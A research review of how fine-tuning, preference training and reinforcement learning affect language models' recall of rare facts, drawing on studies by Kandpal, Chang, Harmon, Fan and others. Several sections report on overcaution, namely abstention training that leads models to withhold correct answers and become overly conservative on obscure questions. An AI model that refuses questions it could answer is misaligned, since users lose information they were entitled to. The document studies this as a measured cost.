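The usual method is to count the pretraining documents that could have taught the model a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used software to find mentions of people, places and things in several pretraining datasets. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and over 55% when around 10,000 did.

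The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. If those shares also hold for rare facts, a count of ten means about three documents contain enough to answer the question.

Two checks count against the idea that questions about obscure things are simply harder. People who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many documents, but only a little on those that had few, because the original model rarely answered those correctly.

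Later work finds the same link in what models write. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, checked 700 sentences from models' answers by hand. They found that 24% were correct when the sentence's subject and object never appeared together in the reference text, compared with 81% when they appeared together at least 20 times.

### How facts strengthen and fade during pretraining

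The number of documents that mention a fact doesn't show how well a model retains it at the end of pretraining. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages they had written about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the pretraining data of partly trained OLMo models. They then tracked the log-probability of the correct completions from one update to the next. The log-probability rose sharply each time a model trained on a passage, then fell as it trained on other text.

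A model therefore learns a fact durably only if new mentions arrive before the gain from earlier ones has disappeared. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each mention raises a fact's log-probability by 1, and other training removes 20% of the accumulated gain every 1,000 updates. Just before each new mention, a fact mentioned every 1,000 updates settles at a gain of 4, while one mentioned every 10,000 updates has a gain of only about 0.1. Chang and colleagues propose that this kind of accumulation and decay explains why models know rare facts poorly.

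Alignment adds more training in which most rare facts never come up, while common facts may appear in some of the prompts and answers. Chang and colleagues also found that models forgot the inserted facts faster with batches of 128 sequences than with batches of 2,048, and alignment often uses batches of 128 or fewer. Joshi and colleagues saw no extra forgetting from small batches at low learning rates, but none of their tests targeted rare facts.

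Frequency only partly explains which facts a model learns and retains. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts through pretraining with more accurate counts of their mentions, reports that models forgot some facts with over 1,000 mentions and learned some with ten or fewer. When a fact appears in training and how its mentions are worded may also matter.

Repeating rare facts during training can make up for their rarity. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models on a database in which each fact appeared exactly once. The models needed 20 or more passes through the data to get close to their lowest error rate, whereas developers usually pretrain for only one or a few passes.

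### Why weakly held facts should go first

A fact's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose that alignment shifts each margin by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Margin before alignment | Chance that the answer becomes wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | about one in a billion |

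The same shifts can change the answers to more than a quarter of weakly held facts without changing the answer to a firmly held one. They also turn some wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a test consists of 100 rare facts, and the model gets 50 right with a margin of 0.3 and 50 wrong with a margin of −0.3. The model loses about 14 right answers and gains about 14, so its accuracy stays at 50%.

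Accuracy falls when the shifts are negative on average, as they would be if alignment made all old answers harder to reach. If the mean shift were −0.5 instead of zero, the model in this example would keep about 17 of its 50 right answers and gain about 3, lowering accuracy to 20%. It would still recall almost all facts with a margin of 3.

This argument assumes that rare facts have smaller margins and that alignment shifts rare and common facts by similar amounts. The pretraining experiments support the first assumption. The second is more doubtful because alignment prompts may overlap more with common subjects. Common facts would then shift more, but their larger margins would also let them shift more before the model failed to recall them.

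### Four outcomes after alignment

When an aligned model no longer gives an answer that the pretrained model gave, it may have answered wrongly or declined to answer, and in either case another prompt may still bring the right answer out. Together with a correct answer, that makes four outcomes: correct, wrong, declined, and correct only under another prompt. In this invented example, a pretrained model gets 40 of 100 obscure questions right, and alignment has the following effect:

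| | Correct after | Wrong after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions right before | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| 60 questions wrong before | 1 | 24 | 35 |
| All 100 questions | 25 | 30 | 45 |

If refusals count as errors, accuracy falls from 40% to 25% and the model seems to have forgotten 16 of the 40 facts it knew. Excluding refusals raises accuracy to 25 out of 55, or 45%, so the model seems to have improved. If another prompt brings back 9 of the 16 missing answers, at most 7 of the 40 facts were erased, and a third prompt might recover some of those.

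In this example, 35 of the 45 refusals replace a wrong answer, so they do not necessarily harm the user. The other 10 withhold a right answer. This is most likely to happen with rare facts, because a model that has learned to decline when its confidence is low will decline most often on those. Hron and colleagues warn that training models to refuse when uncertain could make them overly conservative.

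Fan and colleagues' results include a real case from KnowRL, one of the methods they compared. KnowRL is a form of reinforcement learning that encourages a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge and abstain. They trained four instruct models with it and counted refusals as errors. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, then as a share of the starting score. PopQA tests lesser-known facts, and SimpleQA asks questions that current models find very hard.

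| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6 / 13% | 3.4 / 18% | 0.7 / 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 / 5% | 2.8 / 9% | 3.3 / 57% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.2 / 16% | 6.4 / 36% | 2.5 / 84% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.6 / 2% | 3.3 / 15% | 0.6 / 19% |

All four models lost a larger share of their correct answers on the two harder tests than on TriviaQA. However, three of the four had their largest percentage-point drop on TriviaQA, because they started with more correct answers there. The share lost is the better measure of whether rare facts are more easily forgotten, but on SimpleQA it is calculated from very few correct answers.

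Fan and colleagues report that longer training with KnowRL made Qwen 3 4B refuse more often without improving its accuracy, so refusals probably explain much of its loss. Determining how much would require separate counts of wrong and declined answers. The three tests also differ in more than the rarity of their facts.

Models often answer a factual question correctly only when it is prompted differently. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions directly and then with an instruction to recall related people, places or categories before answering. With the instruction, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 43% to 57% on PopQA and from 54% to 72% on questions about medical codes.

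Some of this hidden knowledge was already hard to reach before alignment. The pretrained version of Qwen 2.5 32B also improved on medical codes with the structured prompt, from 22% to 40%, while the instruct version rose from 38% to 47%. Researchers therefore have to test the alternative prompts on the pretrained model as well. Otherwise they may blame alignment for hiding knowledge that was already hard to reach.

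A prompt can also have little effect on recall or reduce it. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved recall by only 0.8% on average, while forcing them to answer without reasoning lowered it by 6.9%. Researchers who test a reasoning model without letting it reason could therefore mistake its dependence on reasoning for forgetting.

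### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The answers that contractors or a stronger model write for SFT often contain facts that the model being trained doesn't know. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues examined whether fine-tuning on new knowledge makes models hallucinate. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) cites their work for the finding that SFT can increase factual errors, and treats the increase as forgetting.

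The 2026 paper's experiment splits facts according to how well the model knows them before fine-tuning. The training set contains some facts that the model knows very well and some that it doesn't know at all, and a further set of well-known facts stays out of training. Each set measures something different:

- Accuracy on the known training facts shows whether the model has learned the answer format.
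- Accuracy on the unknown training facts shows how much new knowledge it has acquired.
- Accuracy on the held-out facts shows how much old knowledge it has kept.

The facts are isolated, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book, so learning one should give the model no information about another. A lower score on the held-out set is therefore hard to explain as a reasonable update from the new facts. But the experiment probably understates the loss among rare facts, because it leaves out those that the model recalls only weakly or some of the time, which have the smallest margins.

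*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) comes closer to testing the effect of rarity. It fine-tuned Llama 7B and Mistral on questions about either popular or obscure facts, then tested them on other facts sorted by popularity. Models trained on the least popular facts consistently did worse than those trained on popular ones. The choice of training set mattered little for the most popular 10% of test facts and more for the rest. Training on a small set of popular facts matched or outperformed training on the full dataset.

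The margin illustration predicts this pattern, since the same change in training disturbs obscure facts more than popular ones. However, the comparison is between two fine-tuned models, so it can't show how many answers either lost relative to the pretrained model. Both also trained on short factual questions, whereas alignment data consist mostly of longer requests and conversations.

The result suggests that developers who add obscure facts to the SFT data to protect rare knowledge may instead erode it if the model doesn't already know those facts. A possible reason is that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for, and then does the same on questions where it had relevant knowledge.

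### Reinforcement learning and factual recall

Reinforcement learning can make weakly held facts easier to recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruct models to answer factual questions in a few words, without written reasoning, and rewarded them only for correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set, so the models could not improve by memorising answers. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly samples answers from the current model and trains on the correct ones.

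| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| SFT | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| DPO | 64.4 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.2 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

SFT and DPO caused hardly any loss here, and reinforcement learning brought large gains on every test except SimpleQA. Some of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer the graders expect, such as a year instead of a full date. But training on one test usually improved scores on the others, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the tests share conventions.

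To find out which answers improved, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. They looked at the Natural Questions items on which the model's single best answer had been wrong. Reinforcement learning corrected the best answer about 52% of the time when 9 to 16 of the samples had been right, and about 84% of the time when at least 65 had been right.

Training corrected 6% to 13% of the answers to questions that the model had previously got wrong in all 128 samples. The model may already have contained these facts, since a correct answer with a probability of 2% has about an 8% chance of never appearing in 128 samples. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained model found nearly as many right answers as the trained one, so most of the gain came from making existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

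The repair figures don't measure forgetting, because they exclude questions the model answered correctly before training. They also group questions by how easily the model could produce the answer, which is closer to the margin than to the number of documents supporting the answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B-Instruct on PopQA facts whose subject and answer never occur together in a document in large text collections. They then tested it on facts whose subject and answer occur together in many documents, using only questions it had failed in three attempts. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these questions from zero to 10.1%, while SFT on the same data raised it to only 1.0%. Because the questions were chosen for the model's failures, another attempt might produce a few right answers by luck, but the SFT result suggests that luck explains little of the gain from reinforcement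 learning.

Accuracy was higher when the model sampled new training answers more often. It reached 3.4% when the model learned from answers sampled once before training, 7.7% when it sampled new ones for each pass through the data, and 10.1% when it sampled new ones before every update. Repeated training on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, did almost as well, at 9.6%. Both results agree with the experiments on checkable tasks.

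The experiment shows that training on rare facts can help a model recall common ones. It doesn't test whether training on common subjects makes rare facts harder to recall, a question that matters more for alignment.

The reward can matter more than the algorithm. Fan and colleagues trained the same four models on the same questions with their own method, CorVer, whose reward for the final answer penalises refusals and wrong answers equally. Accuracy on PopQA rose with CorVer and fell with KnowRL. For Qwen 3 4B, it went from 17.7% to 22.2% with CorVer and to 11.4% with KnowRL. Both methods train on the model's own answers, so on-policy data did not protect recall when the reward favoured abstaining. KnowRL is the more relevant comparison for safety training and some preference training, because they also reward caution.

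CorVer could harm rare knowledge in a different way, because it also scores each sentence by how often its subject and object occur together in Wikipedia. The score is −0.2 if they never do and +0.1 if they do at least 20 times. A true sentence about a very rare fact therefore gets the same penalty as a false one. PopQA scores still rose by an average of 8 points across six models, perhaps because the reward for a correct final answer outweighed the penalty. A reward model trained on human preferences could have a similar bias if raters trust familiar claims more than obscure ones they can't check.

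### The claim that alignment erases rare facts

In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) state that RLHF imposes an alignment tax on rare knowledge. They attribute this to reward models learning from small datasets about common subjects. The language model then learns to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, or settles into a generic style that omits rare details. They add that heavy instruction tuning can make a model's confidence less accurate on rare facts.

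All of this is plausible, but the survey gives no before-and-after figures to support it. It cites seven works in that passage:

- the InstructGPT paper
- a review of open problems in RLHF
- a paper on how RLHF can suppress minority preferences
- a paper on training helpful and harmless assistants
- a study of how RLHF affects generalisation and the diversity of answers
- a paper on reducing the alignment tax
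- a paper on instruction tuning with answers from GPT-4.

None of the seven sources is mainly about rare facts. InstructGPT's alignment tax included a loss in reading comprehension, but those tests give the model a passage containing the answer, so the loss is little evidence that the model has forgotten rare facts. Suppressing minority preferences is also different from losing rare facts, although the mathematics may be similar. The survey's claim is therefore best treated as a hypothesis.

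Other evidence is indirect. Harmon and colleagues found item-level forgetting on culture and knowledge questions after instruction tuning, but they grouped the questions by subject rather than rarity. No experiment in this section compares recall of rare and common facts before and after ordinary preference or safety training.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need facts whose frequency the researchers control. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) already has a suitable design, although its purpose is to study the deliberate removal of knowledge. It trains models from scratch on invented biographies, with some people appearing often and others rarely. For alignment, the experiment could go as follows:

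1. Mix invented biographies into the pretraining text of a small model, with 3 documents about some people and 300 about others.
2. Give separate copies SFT, preference training and safety training on prompts that mention none of these people. Train another copy on ordinary text for the same number of updates, to show how much any further training would erase.
3. Ask about every fact before and after training, in several wordings, and record whether the answer is correct, wrong, declined or correct only under another prompt.
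4. Retrain each copy on half of the lost facts and test it on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did.

Random sampling can inflate any item-level count of forgetting, especially for rare facts, because the model may answer correctly on only some attempts. Evaluators therefore have to ask each question many times or compare the answers' probabilities directly.

Comparing rare and common facts with the same starting margin would also show why rare facts are fragile. If the model forgets both at the same rate, rarity matters only because it leaves facts with smaller starting margins. If the model forgets the rare facts faster, another factor contributes, such as their absence from the alignment data.

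A version with real facts could use OLMo, whose pretraining data are public, so researchers can count the documents relevant to each fact. It would need a large set of questions. If the pretrained model correctly answers 25% of the questions about the rarest facts, researchers would need 4,000 such questions to find 1,000 facts it knows. A 10% loss among those 1,000 facts would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

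## Before-and-after comparisons of released models and multi-stage pipelines

Controlled experiments can isolate a cause of forgetting, but their training settings may produce far more or far less forgetting than those developers use for released models. Comparing a released model with the checkpoint it started from gives a more realistic estimate of how much a model forgets, but usually doesn't identify the cause.

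Harmon and colleagues made nearly 30 such comparisons, testing models on the same questions before and after a stage of training. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, used 12 benchmarks. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 adds six sets of mathematics problems that require a written answer.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

To correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, Harmon and colleagues subtract the share of questions that would go from right to wrong by chance alone. Let a be the accuracy before training, b the accuracy after it and k the number of options. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, its lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. The expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck is then

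(1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − b)

Suppose a model scores 80% before training and 70% after it on a test with four options, and 15% of the questions went from right to wrong. Lucky guesses before training were 0.2/3, or 6.7% of the questions. The model gets 30% of questions wrong after training, so luck accounts for 30% of that 6.7%, or 2% of all questions, and the corrected loss is 13%. The correction for gains is also 2 points, so the 5% of questions that went from wrong to right become 3%, and the net change is still a loss of 10 points. The paper gives its own example with the same two accuracies, but the result doesn't follow from its formula.

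The formula probably corrects too little. It assumes that questions the model guessed at before training are no harder than average afterwards, but the model usually still doesn't know those answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to the same 60% of four-option questions before and after training and guesses at the rest, so it scores 70% each time. By chance, 7.5% of its answers go from right to wrong (0.4 × ¼ × ¾), but the formula removes only 3% (0.1 × 0.3). Although the model has forgotten nothing, the other 4.5% looks like forgetting.

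Real models' guesses are not independent from one test to the next, so the actual error should be smaller. Results for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, give a rough idea of its size. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly changed this model, and after correction, 1.3% of its answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. The remaining error is presumably larger for weaker models, which guess more.

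Harmon and colleagues also ran every test at least three times and tried a second measure that counts only questions on which two runs agree. The two measures correlated strongly across subjects, which supports the ranking of subjects by how much a model forgot. It doesn't confirm the amounts, because even perfectly correlated measures can give different amounts.

### What instruction tuning costs

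The table compares pretrained models with their instruct versions. Each cell gives the corrected percentage of questions lost, then the percentage gained. The column names come from Harmon and colleagues.

| Model | Overall | Knowledge | Culture | Liberal arts | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.5 / 10.5 | 6.8 / 13.3 | 11.7 / 7.9 | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.5 / 11.4 | 7.7 / 18.9 |
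| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 / 11.0 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.0 / 8.9 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 4.5 / 10.4 | 6.2 / 17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.7 / 8.2 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 / 11.4 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 7.6 / 9.8 | 5.9 / 15.1 | 7.3 / 19.3 |

Harmon and colleagues call a loss of 10% to 20% moderate and anything below that low, so the overall losses are low or barely moderate. Qwen 2.5 lost about as much (6.4% to 8.0%) when its developers continued pretraining it on code. Every model in the table gained more correct answers than it lost, so comparing average scores would have shown no forgetting.

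Larger models lost less overall, and the trend is steeper when the loss is measured as a share of each model's prior knowledge. By that measure, the loss falls from 17% for the smallest Qwen model to 9% for the largest. The pattern also holds for the coding versions of Qwen 2.5, where instruction tuning caused overall losses of 13.0% at 3 billion parameters and 8.4% at 32 billion. Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier study by Luo and colleagues that found the opposite in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, so the benefit of size may depend on the training recipe.

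The knowledge column doesn't follow the trend. It peaks at 23.4% at 14 billion parameters, perhaps because the pretrained model of that size started with an unusually high score and so had more room to fall. After correction for guessing, that model scored 76.9%, well above the 69.4% of the pretrained 32-billion model, while the instruct models' knowledge scores rise with size except for a small dip at 7 billion (55.8%, 52.5%, 57.9% and 61.3%).

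The mathematics gains are probably overestimated. Harmon and colleagues had the pretrained models answer MMLU questions immediately, after a few examples, while the instruct models could write out their reasoning first. Most of the mathematics questions in this column come from MMLU, so part of the gain comes from reasoning before answering. This difference in test conditions could also hide losses in factual subjects, since such reasoning helps models recall facts too.

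These figures also can't separate the damage done by SFT from the damage done by preference training, because the developers of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 used both on their instruct models.

### What the category names cover

Harmon and colleagues describe spikes of forgetting in culture and knowledge, but the tests listed under each category make it doubtful that these spikes reflect the loss of pretrained facts that such studies look for.

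"Culture" consists of two tasks from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one, the model judges whether a sentence about a sportsperson is plausible, and in the other, it picks the film most like a given set of films. The second task doesn't test a fact that the model could forget in the ordinary sense.

"Knowledge" combines two MMLU subjects, "miscellaneous" and "global facts", with MCTest and a BBH task on counting the objects in a list. MCTest asks about a short story in the prompt, so the model can find the answer there. Declines in counting and reading could produce much of the spike.

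Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests together because their results showed similar trends in forgetting. Grouping tests by outcome makes the peaks sharper than grouping them by subject would.

The liberal arts and science columns measure factual knowledge better, because they consist almost entirely of MMLU subjects such as world history, geography, anatomy and astronomy. Losses in these columns range from 4.4% to 8.7%. Gains are about twice the losses in science and roughly equal to them in the liberal arts. These are mostly textbook subjects, so a larger loss of rare facts could go undetected.

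### Why SFT and reinforcement learning look alike here

The study also covers models trained to write long chains of reasoning. The table lists most of them with the overall percentages of questions lost and gained. The first six started from pretrained models, and the rest from models that already had some alignment training.

| Model | Starting point | Main method | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
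| QwQ 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | reinforcement learning | 5.4 / 10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | SFT | 6.0 / 10.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math Instruct 7B | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | reinforcement learning | 21.4 / 6.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | SFT | 8.7 / 14.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 9.3 / 15.4 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 28.8 / 4.2 |
| s1.1 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | SFT, little data | 7.7 / 9.1 |
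| s1.1 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | SFT, little data | 3.9 / 6.2 |
| OpenThinker 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | 12.6 / 7.7 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | 8.4 / 9.7 |
| Nemotron code reasoning 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | 17.7 / 6.7 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | QwQ 32B | reinforcement learning | 1.3 / 1.4 |

Harmon and colleagues see no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues, among others, found a large one in the laboratory. The fairest comparison in the table is between QwQ and R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, which have the same starting point and size. QwQ lost 5.4% and the distilled model lost 6.0%, with standard deviations between runs of 0.3 and 0.2. The difference favours reinforcement learning but is hardly larger than the noise.

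In the two models that started from Qwen 2.5 Math, by contrast, reinforcement learning caused more than twice as much loss as SFT. This result is due in large part to how Qwen 2.5 Math Instruct answers. It often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Its losses shrank when Harmon and colleagues used another language model instead of pattern-matching software to find the final answers, though the overall trends stayed the same.

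They suggest that the two methods give similar results because the data are similar, since a model that practises mathematics covers the same material whether it learns from rewards or from worked solutions. The two Llama models support this emphasis on data, because both had SFT from the same pretrained model, yet OpenMath2, which trained only on mathematics, lost three times as much as R1-Distill-Llama. Models trained on a mixture of subjects generally lost less than those trained only on mathematics or code. But some of the measured loss in the narrowly trained models again comes from format. By this measure, OpenMath2 lost more than half of what its starting model knew across all subjects, and it is hard to believe that so much knowledge was lost.

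A real advantage for reinforcement learning might not show up in released models for other reasons. Developers usually run reinforcement learning after SFT, so a model in the reinforcement-learning group may carry damage from the earlier SFT stage. Developers also tune their settings before a release, which could narrow the gap between the two methods. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler SFT closes most of that gap in the laboratory.

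The comparison also classifies some models inconsistently. Harmon and colleagues describe OpenThinker3 as an SFT model in their main text but as a product of reinforcement learning in their appendix. They list OpenMath2 among the models trained from an instruct model, but the starting scores they give for it are identical to those of pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison includes so few reinforcement-learning models that moving a single model between groups could change the conclusion. The study is good evidence that data and settings matter more than the choice of method across today's releases, but it doesn't refute the experiments that changed only the method.

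### Weight changes and model merging

Harmon and colleagues measured how far the weights of four 7-billion-parameter models had moved, as a percentage of the norm of the starting weights. They wanted to explain why merging models sometimes fails, but their measurements can also be compared with forgetting.

| Model | Change in the weights | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 7B | 0.6% | 7.7% |
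| OpenThinker 7B | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | about 20% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 87% | 7.6% |

The coding model's weights moved more than a hundred times as far as those of s1.1, but it lost about the same share of questions. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and the coding model started from a pretrained model rather than an instruct one. Still, the table is consistent with the sweeps in which weight distance did not identify the runs with the most forgetting. Long training on a broad mixture can move the weights far while still rehearsing much of the old material.

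Merging averages the weights of two models, in the hope of combining the old knowledge with the new skill:

merged weights = α · (weights before) + (1 − α) · (weights after)

How far a model had moved from its starting model affected how well the two merged. Merging OpenThinker with its starting model brought a marginal overall improvement. Merging OpenThinker3 with the same starting model produced a model that often repeated words or phrases without ever giving an answer. Four mixtures of Qwen 2.5 7B and its coding version lost 6.1% to 13.9% of questions compared with the pretrained model and 9.5% to 15.3% compared with the coding model. Harmon and colleagues note that they merged only two models at a time, while successful studies often merge eight or more. Their results suggest that merging helps after light fine-tuning but works poorly after heavy training, where a remedy is most needed.

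### Whether losses add up over several stages

Some of the models in the study form sequences in which each model is the starting point for the next. The table lists the scores that Harmon and colleagues report for each step, corrected for guessing.

| Sequence | Liberal arts | Science | Knowledge | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → Instruct → s1.1 | 81.9 → 80.9 → 82.4 | 69.7 → 76.5 → 82.2 | 69.4 → 61.3 → 71.2 | 78.9 → 62.1 → 56.7 |
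| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ → INTELLECT-2 | 81.9 → 86.1 → 86.0 | 69.7 → 85.0 → 85.0 | 69.4 → 65.2 → 67.5 | 78.9 → 59.8 → 60.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Instruct → OpenThinker3 | 74.2 → 73.0 → 67.5 | 56.5 → 65.2 → 69.2 | 58.4 → 52.5 → 66.6 | 64.8 → 45.3 → 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Instruct → Nemotron code reasoning | 74.2 → 73.0 → 52.8 | 56.5 → 65.2 → 47.7 | 58.4 → 52.5 → 42.6 | 64.8 → 45.3 → 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Coder → Coder Instruct | 74.2 → 67.6 → 63.3 | 56.5 → 52.0 → 54.3 | 58.4 → 56.4 → 52.5 | 64.8 → 60.8 → 37.8 |

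Not every stage adds to the loss. In the first row, the knowledge score falls by 8 points after instruction tuning, then recovers completely after SFT on a small set of worked solutions. Those solutions can't have taught the model the missing trivia or how to read a story. More likely, the longer reasoning they encourage made existing skills easier to use, so most of the earlier drop was probably access loss. In the second row, the scores level off because the last stage changed so little.

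In the last two rows, unlike the others, the liberal arts score falls twice, by a total of 21 points for the code-reasoning model and 11 for Coder Instruct. Both sequences include training on a narrow subject. The culture score falls twice in four of the five rows, but its two tasks are weak tests of knowledge.

The spread between repeated tests shows which of these changes are too large to be sampling noise. For Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, the liberal arts loss was 5.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the gain was 4.6% with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the one-point fall could easily be noise. The recovery in knowledge after s1.1 training is too large to be noise, with a gain of 11.3% and a loss of 2.3%, each with a standard deviation of about 1 or less. Both falls in the training stages leading to Coder Instruct and the fall after OpenThinker3 training also exceed the noise. However,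 the repeated tests only resample a finished model's answers. Nobody retrained these models to measure how much the results of training vary.

Adding up the losses from each stage can exaggerate the total. Between pretrained Qwen 2.5 32B and its instruct version, 15.3% of the knowledge questions went from right to wrong. In the next stage, 2.3% went from right to wrong and 11.3% went from wrong to right. The total loss since pretraining is about 4% if all of those gains were on questions lost in the first stage and the new losses were on questions the pretrained model had also got wrong. It is nearly 18% if none of the gains were on questions lost in the first stage and the new losses were on questions the pretrained model had got right. Only a direct comparison of the first and last models would show the actual total. Harmon and colleagues have released the results for individual questions,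 so other researchers could make that comparison without running the models again.

### Open releases with a checkpoint for every stage

Open projects that publish each intermediate model make it easier to tell which training stage causes a loss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, reports benchmark scores for its instruct models at successive stages. It also reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates in SFT and DPO than the Tülu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1. A difference in forgetting between OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 could therefore come from the learning rate, even though the stages have the same names.

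The successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), has separate SFT, preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages for a reasoning model called Think and an ordinary assistant called Instruct. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studies how varied the models' answers are, sets out how the 7-billion-parameter versions fit together:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
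| Starting point | pretrained model | Think after SFT |
| SFT | about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers | about 2.2 million examples from several sources, without reasoning traces |
| DPO | about 200,000 pairs | about 260,000 pairs, including multi-turn conversations |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts, no KL penalty | the same stage as Think |

Instruct therefore goes through two rounds of SFT before preference training. If it recalled fewer facts than the pretrained model, either the reasoning traces or the examples that replaced them could have caused the loss. Comparing the two models after SFT wouldn't identify the cause either, because they differ in their teachers, the presence of written reasoning and total training.

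The release also includes six models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, without SFT or DPO. These are more useful for studying forgetting because only one stage separates them from pretraining. Four of them have the same starting point but were trained with different rewards, for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks, so differences between these four would mostly reflect the prompts and the reward. Comparing them with the SFT models is harder because the amounts of training are very different: reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts, while SFT used 2.3 million reasoning traces.

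Every study of released models also has a selection problem. Developers try many settings and release the checkpoint that did best on their own tests, which often include MMLU. A version that lost ten points on it would probably not be released. Low forgetting on popular benchmarks may therefore be due to this selection as much as to the training method, and it is weak evidence that the model kept facts nobody tests.

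Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *CapTrack* by training the models themselves. They applied several training methods to models from different families, with up to 80 billion parameters. The models drifted noticeably in knowledge, default behaviour and robustness. No remedy worked in every case, and differences between model families persisted, which is a reason not to generalise from a few Qwen and Llama models.

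### Reinforcement learning in sequence

Several recent pipelines run reinforcement learning on one subject after another. Training on subjects in sequence caused catastrophic forgetting in the small networks of 1989, and the pipelines' developers disagree about how serious the problem still is.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, gives the most optimistic account. Its developers argue that sequential reinforcement learning inherently resists forgetting. In SFT, examples from an earlier subject disappear once training moves on, unless someone includes them again. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training answers, so old behaviour that is still useful keeps appearing in them. This argument works best for general habits such as careful reasoning. A date or a chemical name that no current prompt calls for will not appear in the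 answers, so the training doesn't rehearse it.

The developers expect forgetting when the rewards for two subjects conflict on similar prompts, for example when one stage rewards short answers and another rewards detailed working. They removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from the stage that trains on human preferences, to keep it from undermining those skills. They also put general training before specialised training, so that generic habits would not overwrite specialised ones. Removing the prompts may have a drawback, because overlapping prompts can also serve as rehearsal when the rewards agree.

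*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is more cautious about the order, stating that the best one depends on the model's behaviour. For instance, strict instruction following can conflict with human preferences, so the developers chose an order that limits such interference. They also combined subjects that don't conflict into a single stage to reduce the number of transitions, and added on-policy distillation from several teachers, which they describe as effective at recovering benchmark scores that fell during earlier, more specialised stages. The need for this distillation suggests that sequential reinforcement learning is less resistant to forgetting than the first paper implied.

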